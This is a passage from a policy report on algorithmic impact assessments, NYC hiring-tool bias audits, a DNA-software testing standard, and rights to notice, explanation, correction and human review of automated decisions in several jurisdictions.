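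The tool's scoring produces some odd results. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision, and no points elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. A system with maximum points for project, system and data but none for impact would score 56%, which is Level III. No real system would look like either, but data questions carry slightly more weight than all the questions about harm to people combined.

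Missing knowledge also lowers the score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. For risk questions, however, a department that has never looked into a risk can appear safer than one that has looked and found it. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design, when they know least, and again before the system goes live. The second round should correct early guesses if the department has found the answers by then.

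Many systems never come near these boundaries. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage a workload of claims list a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The tool received no deduction and was rated Level I, with no peer review and no notice to claimants. In its *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledged doubts about the scoring and about the adequacy of the measures for low-impact projects, and listed both as matters for future reviews. The 80% threshold and the 15% deduction are still in place.

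### Who checks the answers

The usual objection to impact assessments is that organisations assess themselves and will give favourable answers, which they can do without lying. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) asked students to complete the Canadian questionnaire and two others. One student wanted to revisit a finished draft to see which other answers "would result in a lower score". A team could do the same to find a safer design, or only to make its existing design sound safer. Another student noticed that many of the mitigation questions were about whether a procedure existed, and that an in-house one was acceptable, with no requirements for what it should contain.

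Robodebt shows how much an impact assessment depends on who completes it. The Canadian tool includes a question on whether a project needs new legal authority. The Australian department would have answered yes in February 2015 but no by early March, although neither the formula nor the law had changed.

Outside review is the best reply to this objection. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that systems at Levels II to IV must undergo peer review. The 2024 proposals would have reviewers examine the assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system. But the department picks the reviewers, and its own answers in the assessment determine whether it needs any. If it scores a system at 25% when the right score is 30%, no reviewer will be there to correct it. Publishing the answers helps because outsiders can compare them with claimants'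 experiences, but only if the answers are specific enough to contradict.

The European Law Institute's model rules go further for high-risk systems. A public authority would submit its draft report to a board of independent experts, publish the draft with the experts' opinion, invite public comments, and take the opinion and comments into account in its final version. This process would be slow and expensive for hundreds of minor systems, but it is easy to justify for a model that refuses disability claims.

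### Rating each right separately

In May 2026 the European Commission's research directorate issued an assessment method that does not produce a total score, for researchers applying for EU funding for projects involving AI. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes the steps. For each fundamental right, the assessor considers how likely harm is, how many people it could reach, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to undo, then gives the right a rating of low, medium, high or very high. The method uses no numbers and does not allow averaging across rights.

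The disability example shows why the ban on averaging matters. Suppose the agency rates the risks to privacy, freedom of expression and consumer protection as low, and the risk of discrimination against people with mental illness as very high. If it scored these risks 1, 1, 1 and 4, the average would be 1.75, a little under "medium". Good data security would offset discrimination in the average, even though it does not help the people the model wrongly refused. Under the Commission's method, the very high rating stays visible and the agency has to deal with it.

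Alessandro Mantelero, the law professor who devised the method, also led the working group behind a similar model in Catalonia. The Catalan data protection authority presented that model in January 2025, after testing it on four real cases, and on 7 October 2026 released free software that guides organisations through it. According to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, the user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect, gives each right four risk ratings, enters mitigation measures and receives a recalculated figure for the remaining risk. The authority warns that the results "depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization".

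Rating rights separately prevents offsetting, but it still relies on self-assessment. Two teams may also disagree about whether a risk is high or very high, and no formula will settle it. Canada's score is crude, but anyone can recalculate it, and each score carries fixed duties. The Commission's note creates no duties and, according to its disclaimer, "does not constitute official EU guidance". A legislature could combine the two methods by basing the level of duties on the worst single rating instead of the sum.

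### What European and Californian law requires

| Assessment | Who must make it | Who sees it | If the risk stays high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR data protection impact assessment | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | The data protection authority, if it asks or if a high risk remains | The organisation must consult the authority, which can prohibit the processing |
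| AI Act fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | The market surveillance authority, which polices the Act | Article 27 sets no consequence |
| California risk assessment | Businesses covered by the state's privacy act, for significant automated decisions and other risky processing | The privacy agency receives a summary and can demand the full report | The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits |
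| European Law Institute model rules | Public authorities, if a legislature adopts the rules | For high-risk systems, independent experts and the public | The authority must take their comments into account |

The GDPR's assessment is the oldest of these duties and has the strongest consequence. Article 35 requires a description of the processing, a judgement on whether it is necessary and proportionate, an analysis of the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and the measures to address those risks. It specifically covers extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them. National practice has varied. The *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), which the board of EU data protection authorities (EDPB) adopted for public consultation in March, offers a common form.

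Although this assessment already covers all rights on paper, organisations analyse everything in the categories of data protection, according to the Commission's note, and this "largely obscures the rationale" for other rights. For example, a benefits agency may explain at length how it encrypts medical files and how long it keeps them, but say little about who will wrongly lose their income.

Article 27 of the AI Act addresses that weakness. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the assessment's origins and proposes the elements of a template. Before first use, the deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can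 complain. It can build on an existing data protection assessment. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

The duty, now postponed to 2 December 2027, applies only to certain deployers, as CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) explains. A public hospital using the hiring tool from the earlier example would have to carry out an assessment under Article 27, but a private employer would not, even though the Act classes the tool as high-risk. The employer would still need to carry out a data protection impact assessment, because the tool ranks people automatically and decides who gets an interview.

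California's version requires a business to weigh the benefits of the processing against its negative effects on consumers, taking safeguards into account. The business must complete the assessment before it starts the processing, although it has until the end of 2027 for processing already under way before 2026. It must review the assessment at least every three years. The business does the weighing itself, and it may receive the benefits while consumers bear the harm.

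### Whether assessments change anything

Critics also say that nobody can foresee what a system will do, which is partly true, especially for general-purpose models. In Johnson and Heidari's study, the students who assessed a general-purpose chatbot found that parts of all three questionnaires did not seem to apply to it. The Canadian guidance calls for regular reviews because risks are difficult to anticipate fully during development. But many serious failures could have been detected without foresight. In Robodebt, the department had a sample of hand-checked cases that was enough to expose the faulty arithmetic.

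Johnson and Heidari's results suggest that a questionnaire can at least direct attention. In an 80-minute university class in March 2023, they divided 38 students into teams. Each team completed the Canadian questionnaire, a US government one or Microsoft's for an imagined video chatbot that would either interview job candidates or serve general purposes. Afterwards, half the students had changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. Their average level of concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Only five students named stereotyping as a top concern, and all five had used Microsoft's form, which prompted them to consider it.

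This is weak evidence. There was no comparison group, so some students might have changed their answers only because somebody asked them twice, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. The students also had no product to alter and no manager who wanted it released. The finding about stereotyping is the most convincing, because the result differed between the forms. It also suggests a drawback, since a harm that the form omits may get less attention.

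There is even less evidence on stopping a project. Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that organisations had abandoned, of which 77 (85%) were already in use. They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects and another 5 that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Technical problems contributed to 14 of these 17 cases, ethical concerns to 3 and legal concerns to 1. Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to build a system.

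The database favours scandals, which mostly involve systems in use, and the survey is tiny. Neither tested impact assessments. Still, the survey gives a reason for assessments to cover cost and feasibility as well as rights, because a manager who would overrule an ethical worry may listen when told that the training data cannot support the prediction. Canada should be able to produce better evidence on assessments. Departments there complete the questionnaire twice, and comparing the two versions would show what they changed in between, but they have to publish only the final one.

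The burden of impact assessments matters because there is so little proof that they help. Opponents of Colorado's original law cited the burden on small firms as a reason to repeal it. A company with ten employees has no ethics team and may know little about the software it rents. Free tools such as the Catalan one reduce the expense. But the quicker a form is to complete, the closer it comes to a "simple checklist", which *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls inherently dangerous.

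If assessment is voluntary, a firm that suspects its system of discriminating has a reason not to investigate, because a written finding could later help someone sue it. A legal duty to assess removes the advantage of not knowing. Dividing the work is a better way to reduce the burden on small firms. The developer would assess the model once, and each deployer would add only what is particular to its own use. Colorado's first law did something similar. It excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the assessment if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended, and passed on the developer's assessment to consumers. The law's repeal removed the duty from large companies as well.

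## Testing for discrimination and auditing the result

An impact assessment predicts who may be harmed, while a bias audit measures one kind of harm by comparing how often members of different groups receive the favourable outcome. New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, is the best-documented case because employers must publish a summary of each audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found that only about 5% of 391 employers had posted one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller has called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The audits that exist still show how the method works and where it goes wrong.

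### What the auditor calculates

The auditor usually starts with records of people the tool has already assessed, which the employer or vendor supplies. The records give each applicant's result and, where the applicant stated them, sex and race or ethnicity. The auditor compares results by sex, then by race or ethnicity, then by combinations of the two, such as Asian men and Black women.

For a tool that selects people, the arithmetic is short. Suppose it selects 200 of 500 men and 128 of 400 women:

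- Men's selection rate: 200 ÷ 500 = 40%
- Women's selection rate: 128 ÷ 400 = 32%
- Women's impact ratio: 32% ÷ 40% = 0.80

The men have the highest rate, so their own ratio is 1.

US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the women's ratio is exactly 0.80, and it would have been 0.79 if the tool had selected one fewer woman. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls this four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal test for discrimination.

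The rule also does not account for chance. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap as large as the one in the example would arise about 1.3% of the time, so the difference is probably real even though the ratio passes. With 20 of 50 men and 12 of 40 women selected, the ratio would fail at 0.75, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time.

New York's law requires the ratio but sets no minimum for it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, although federal, state and city discrimination laws would still apply. The published summary must give the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, the number of people whose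 group is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer needs a new audit every year. The required comparisons do not cover age, disability or pregnancy.

### How the choice of data changes the result

Auditors have to use data from real hiring if there is enough for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the city has not defined. If there is too little, they may use test data, and the city requires only that the summary include an explanation. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits, in 44 reports, that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results did not measure how the tool treats applicants.

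Real data can be a poor match too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) studied published audits and built software to automate new ones for their company, Eticas. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* reports that the law let auditors use data from any place and period, and that the mix of groups in some audits suggested the applicants were not from New York. They recommend using only the last 12 months of data from hiring relevant to the city.

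Auditors may not infer an applicant's race or sex, for instance from a name. This rule avoids wrong guesses, but it leaves everyone who declined to answer out of the ratios. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much missing answers could change the impact ratios. Suppose another 100 people in the first example had left the question about sex blank. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could range from 25.6% (128 ÷ 500) if the tool rejected them all to 45.6% (228 ÷ 500) if it selected them all. With the men's rate held at 40%, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.14. By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely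 to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

**Pooled data.** An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, which can reverse the result:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 405 of 900 (45%) | 0.75 |
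| Employer B | 180 of 900 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 1.75 |

Women are selected at lower rates than men at both employers, and both employers fail the four-fifths rule. The pooled audit would give women an impact ratio of 1 and men 0.57, so a reader would conclude that the tool disadvantages men. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because Employer A selects a much larger share of its applicants, and nine in ten of the women applied there.

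An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Employers A and B both contributed data, so each could publish the pooled figures instead of its own. The employers need not have been hiring for similar jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website. They also found apparently identical results in audits posted by different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, for tools from the vendor HireVue.

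Combining different jobs within one company can hide a gap in the same way. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools passed bias audits but discriminated by race and role. Publishing results separately for each employer and type of job would expose such gaps, although each comparison would include fewer people.

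An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because one selection can sharply change a very small group's ratio. If the highest selection rate is 40%, a group of five has a ratio of 0.5 when one member is selected and 1 when two are. But because the limit is a percentage, it also applies to groups that are large enough to measure. In a pooled audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people.

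Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the rule because it excludes the same communities every time. In the 2020 census, Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander women were about 0.02% of New York's population, and men of two or more races were 1.57%. A minimum number of people would be a better threshold than a percentage. For groups below it, the auditor could publish the counts without a ratio and combine several years of data.

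### Scores and cut-offs

Many tools give applicants a score and let the employer choose the passing score. The city's first draft rules compared the groups' average scores. A second version replaced the average with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) dates that version to December 2022. The auditor divides each group's scoring rate by the highest one. This in effect assumes that the employer accepts the top half of applicants, which few employers do.

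Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that both versions can miss bias. They work for Holistic AI, an audit firm that produced about a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues later collected. They argue that a scoring tool gives groups equal outcomes only if the groups do equally well at every possible cut-off, and the median is just one cut-off.

In one of their invented examples, half of each group scores around 30. The other half scores around 70 in group A and around 80 in group B. About half of each group is above the median, so the ratio is close to 1. If the scores in each higher-scoring half have a standard deviation of 5 points and the employer interviews everyone above 75, it would interview about 8% of group A and 42% of group B, a ratio of 0.19.

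Filippi and colleagues then tested real data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models and accepted candidates who scored 50 or more out of 100. They calculated ratios by sex and by ethnicity for each model, making 20 comparisons. In four of these, using the median instead of the company's real cut-off changed whether a group's ratio was below 0.8. In three of the four, the ratio was below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median, and in the fourth it was the other way round. One of the three gaps was tiny, between 0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the cut-off. The largest was for candidates of two or more ethnicities, whose ratio was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off.

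The median was usually adequate for this company, whose cutoff was near the middle of its range. The invented example shows how much worse the median could be for an employer that accepts only the top few per cent, but Filippi and colleagues had no real data from such an employer.

They propose two replacements, both of which use every cut-off. One averages the impact ratio over all the shares of applicants an employer might reject:

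average ratio = ∫₀¹ IR(p) dp

Here IR(p) is the group's impact ratio when the employer rejects a share p of all applicants. The other measure is the proportion of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. The average stayed above 0.8 in two of the three cases the median had missed, so it does not reliably solve the problem. If the employer has a fixed cut-off, the auditor should calculate the ratio at that cut-off, as Filippi and colleagues recommend. Their measures are more useful to a vendor whose customers choose different cut-offs.

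### Auditing the whole hiring process

A New York audit covers one tool, but a job applicant goes through a series of decisions. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) follows candidates through all of them at Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service. An employer sends in a vacancy. An analyst turns it into search terms, runs the search on the commercial platform TalentClue, reads the profiles it returns and sends a shortlist to the employer. This audit divided the process into seven stages and used about 497,000 records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

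Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different once Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies by type:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
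| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

Women therefore fell behind in full-time and better-paid work. Candidates aged 55 and over were missing, although they are 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may have been excluded at some stage or removed from the dataset. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted at less than a third of the men's rate, but there were only 285 such records.

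The audit could not establish what caused the gaps. The platform let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded which filters they used. TalentClue did not disclose how it matched and ranked people. The data lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, and 24% of the records gave no gender. One person can also appear in many of the 497,000 records, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it would be with 497,000 different people.

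It is doubtful that an audit of the New York kind would have cleared this system, although Galdón-Clavell, who also runs Eticas, concludes that it would. The system would have passed if the auditor had compared only candidates with hires, but New York's method also applies to a tool used for shortlisting. In 2017 the overall shortlisting rate was about 18% and the gap between men and women was about 6.5 percentage points, large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. By 2022 the gap was 1.3 points, so the result would have depended on the year of the audit, which is one reason to keep measuring after release. The stronger finding is that an overall figure can hide a gap in the better jobs.

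### Who audits, and what they can see

New York's auditors must be independent, which means they cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. However, the city does not approve or license auditors, and the company under audit chooses and pays its own. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call this an external audit. They distinguish it from a third-party audit, which is done by someone the company did not hire, such as a regulator or a journalist.

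An auditor who depends on fees has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, and a company can look for a more lenient auditor. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The lack of published failures does not prove the auditor was biased, because a company may stop using a tool that fails and never publish the audit.

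Access is the other difficulty. An auditor can calculate all of New York's ratios from a spreadsheet without ever using the tool. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the city's audits and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting even the data they thought they needed. Each kind of access answers different questions:

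| What the auditor can examine | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past results | Whether groups had different outcomes | Why they differed, and whether the records are complete |
| The working model, through test inputs | How the output changes when one detail changes | Why the developer built it that way, and how recruiters use the output |
| Training data | Whether some groups are scarce or past decisions were skewed | How the finished model behaves |
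| Training code and procedure | What the developer told the model to optimise | How the finished model behaves |
| The deployer's process | Real cut-offs, search terms and human overrides | How the model produces its scores |

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning they can send the model inputs of their choice and see the outputs. An auditor could submit the same résumé twice, changing only a women's football team to a men's one, and compare the scores, whereas past records rarely contain such a pair. Black-box access also lets the vendor keep its code secret, and auditors can use the same test on different models. Training data and code are weaker evidence of how a model behaves, because developers can build quite different models from the same data.

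An audit works only if the model the auditor tests is the one employers use. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that auditors rely on what the company gives them. They suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited systems at random and run each one alongside its developer and auditor to check the data. This seems a cheaper way to discourage false reporting than inspecting every system, as long as companies cannot predict which systems regulators will choose.

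To explain the Barcelona results, the auditor needed the analysts' search terms and reasons for rejecting candidates, which the agency had never recorded. Even full access to a model would not have explained the results without that information.

### Audits that meet a standard and still fall short

Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, observe that compliance audits lack defined norms and standardised practices. Experience in forensic science gives reason for caution about relying on an agreed standard as the remedy.

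American crime laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular suspect. Before using it in criminal cases, a laboratory must test it on samples whose contributors it knows. In 2020 a standards body published ASB 018, a set of requirements for these tests. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined five public test reports, more than 280 pages in all, on a program called STRmix. They listed everything the standard said a laboratory "shall" do and read each requirement as permissively as possible. They found that all five reports could be read as compliant, but that all five fell short of the standard's stated aims.

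- **The tests left out the human user.** An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample. Two laboratories entered the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. When New York's laboratory used its analysts' estimates, they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures.
- **Nobody defined failure in advance.** Maryland's laboratory found that the software missed true contributors up to 16% of the time and wrongly implicated others up to 1.3% of the time. It reported that the software had performed "as expected", but it had never stated what it expected.
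- **No report limited the software's use.** The standard's main purpose was to identify the kinds of sample for which the software is reliable. None of the laboratories used the errors they found to rule out any kind of sample.

Jin and colleagues attribute these gaps to the standard's wording. It required laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, which they can do without measuring anything. It was also unclear about which parts of the test the laboratory had to do itself, and some reports suggest that the software's developer did part of the work.

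The study is better evidence of what the standard allows than of what laboratories usually do. Only one of the reports claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three were older than the standard. STRmix's makers count 91 American laboratories as users, so five reports are a small sample. But the standard's weak wording matters, because at least one federal court has treated compliance with such standards as a reason to admit the software's results as evidence.

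### Fixed metrics or a duty to justify

New York prescribes a calculation for testing discrimination, but Galdón-Clavell would prefer to make organisations justify the methods and benchmarks they choose, because the relevant comparison differs between a warehouse, a hospital and a public employment service. European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so European auditors already have to explain why a given gap between groups matters.

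The case for a fixed metric is that outsiders can check and compare the results. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits only because the law made auditors report the same figures. Even so, 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Auditors who make mistakes with a single division are unlikely to do better with methods they design themselves. Without a fixed metric, a company can also try several datasets and measures and publish the most flattering result.

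However, an impact ratio does not measure how well a tool chooses employees. Software that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample but would be useless for hiring. A low ratio also does not show why the groups differ. A mandatory pass mark would attach some consequence to the ratio, but it would also reward companies for adjusting the data until the ratio reached 0.80.

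The DNA study suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Jin and colleagues want a standard to make each laboratory state, before testing, what result would count as failure, rather than set one error rate for every laboratory. A hiring law could similarly make each employer state, before an audit, what gap it would not accept and what it would do if the audit found such a gap. The law would still require every auditor to report selection rates at the employer's real cut-off, separately for each employer and type of job, along with the number of people whose group is unknown. An employer could still set a lenient limit, but applicants and regulators could see and challenge it.

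## Notice, explanation and human review

A bias audit compares groups, so it cannot show why the tool rejected a particular applicant. In the earlier hiring example, nobody opened the files of 180 applicants. One of those applicants has worked for the same company since 2021, as her résumé shows. The tool misread the dates, recorded that she left in 2021, and scored her as someone who had been out of work for years. With the right dates she would have ranked 14th of 200, but she ranked 64th, and the recruiter read only the top 20.

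California's and Colorado's new rules both cover a case like hers, but they place their main duties at different points.

| Step | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Detailed notice of how the tool works and of the applicant's rights | Public notice that the employer uses such a tool, and how to learn more |
| Choice | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | None |
| After a refusal | Explanation if the applicant asks | Plain-language account within 30 days, without a request; more if she asks |
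| Correction | General right under the state's privacy law | Right to correct factual errors in the data used |
| Human review | Only if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | On request, where commercially reasonable |

### Before the decision

In California, a business must give the applicant notice no later than when it collects the data it will process. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the notice covers the kinds of personal information that affect the output, what the output is, whether it is the only factor in the decision, what role any human plays, and what happens to people who opt out. The business must also tell the applicant that she can ask for an explanation later and that it may not retaliate if she uses her rights.

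Colorado requires much less at this stage. An employer can comply by posting a prominent public notice, such as a link beside the "apply" button. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) writes that both states require notice up front, but Colorado gives people most of their rights only after an adverse outcome.

California's opt-out may not help this applicant, although it looks like the stronger protection. A business can avoid offering it by providing an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the business need not offer either one for an admission or hiring decision if it uses the tool solely to assess someone's ability to perform and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A similar exception covers allocating work and setting pay. An employer relying on the hiring exception would still have to give the applicant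 detailed notice of the tool, but she could neither opt out nor appeal its decision. The employer also judges for itself whether the tool works. A tool that reads most résumés correctly could plausibly qualify, even though it failed her.

Lenders have no equivalent exception, but California's privacy act exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, including much of what a bank collects for a consumer loan.

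Australia's new duty requires only general notice. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions those are. The duty covers decisions a program makes alone and those it contributes to substantially and directly. Organisations do not have to write to the person affected. Someone who received a Robodebt notice and read such a policy would have learned that a program used her income data, but not that it had averaged her income.

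A notice is useful mainly because it lets applicants exercise their later rights, particularly in California, where they get an explanation only if they know to ask for one. Few applicants who need a job will withdraw because of a notice.

### What counts as an explanation

After receiving the plain-language account of the decision that Colorado requires, the applicant can ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the personal data it used. The employer must provide these details only to the extent that the developer has supplied them. Staney reports that the adopted rules give the employer 15 days to answer.

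A poor explanation of her rejection might read:

> We use an automated system as part of our hiring process. After careful consideration against our internal standards, we have decided not to take your application further.

An adequate one might read:

> An automated tool scored and ranked all 200 applications for this job. A recruiter read the top 20. You ranked 64th, so nobody read yours. The main reason for your rank was a lack of recent experience, because the tool recorded from your résumé that your last job ended in 2021. If it had recorded that you still held that job, you would have ranked 14th. You can use the link below to correct this record or ask for a person to read your application.

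The first letter gives her nothing to check, and the "careful consideration" it mentions never took place. The second states the information that decided the result, so she can see at once that the information is wrong. It also shows that the error affected the result, which gives her grounds for asking the employer to look again. An error that made only the difference between 64th and 60th place would not have been worth pursuing.

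Regulators may accept a partly specific explanation. In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law rejected references to "internal standards or policies" as too vague, but treated "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. By that measure, a letter that gave "employment history" as the reason would pass, and the recipient would probably assume that other people had better careers.

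Other parts of the draft were stricter. If a principal reason for a decision was an inference, the employer had to identify the inference and the data behind it, and if it was a score, the employer had to disclose the score. In one example, a landlord who doubles a tenant's deposit has to disclose a property-damage risk score of 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score. The draft also said that a deployer breaks the law if it cannot explain how the system influenced the decision, so a company could not comply by saying that its vendor's model was too complicated. The attorney general later revised this text, so these details show the state's thinking but may not match its current requirements.

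Lenders already send rejected applicants a statement of reasons under federal credit law. Colorado lets them use that notice instead of sending a second one, provided it includes the information the state requires about the system and the applicant's rights.

### The European right and trade secrets

In the EU's leading case on explanation, C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it invoked trade secrecy. The Court of Justice ruled on the case on 27 February 2025.

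Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computing step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might comply by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The sentence about ranking 14th in the adequate letter gives this kind of information.

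A company can explain a refusal by naming a change that would have reversed it. If the model uses hundreds of inputs, many changes could have done so, and the company chooses which to mention. It could name one that is true but useless, such as ten more years of experience. Naming one change also doesn't show whether the model's general approach is fair, which has to be checked through the assessments and audits described earlier.

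The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled out national laws, such as an Austrian provision, that normally deny access when a trade secret is at stake.

Colorado lets a deployer make the initial decision to withhold a trade secret, as long as it tells the applicant that it has withheld something. An applicant who objects must then persuade the attorney general to take up the matter. Under the European approach, the party that benefits from secrecy does not make the decision, but someone rejected for a €10 contract needs unusual persistence to get such a decision from anyone else.

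Britain has allowed more automation but kept safeguards for individuals. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must give the person information about it, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Spain adds a collective right through its Workers' Statute, which since 2021 has entitled works councils to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. A works council can ask why a tool marks down career gaps, a pattern that is hard to see from a single rejection letter.

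### Correcting the data

Colorado lets the applicant correct the wrong date once she spots it. The right to correct covers factually incorrect or materially inaccurate data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the right also overrides some exceptions in the state's general privacy law, including one for data under federal financial privacy rules.

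She can therefore make the employer record that she is still employed, but she cannot demand a better score. Even after the correction, the rejection will stand unless someone runs the tool again or reads her file, so she needs to ask for reconsideration as well.

In her case the error came from her own résumé, but a borrower or tenant may have to trace an error through several companies. The August draft required deployers to name each source of personal data, including the original source when the data came through a broker. The October draft kept this rule and gave deployers 15 days to list every third party that held relevant data that the deployer did not hold.

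Crenshaw objects that a business with many vendors cannot trace data this far, and that the statute requires only types, categories and sources. The Chamber of Commerce would let deployers report categories, such as "public records", or at most name the company that supplied the data directly. Tracing data is difficult for a small employer using rented software, but a tenant cannot write to "public records" to remove somebody else's eviction from her record. If the deployer named only its direct supplier, she would have to work back through the chain one request at a time. The deployer could avoid this by requiring its vendor to list the sources when they sign the contract.

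Crenshaw also wants to exclude final scores from the data that people can obtain, in case they use the scores to work out how a model operates. An applicant can learn very little about a model from one score. A fraud ring could learn more by submitting thousands of applications and comparing the scores, but that is a reason to limit suspicious requests rather than refuse everyone.

### What makes a review real

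According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, Colorado's act requires meaningful human review to be done by a trained person who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision, considers relevant primary evidence, and does not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations and the principal factors behind it. Crenshaw's submission omits most of these requirements, describing the statute as requiring only a trained person with authority to override.

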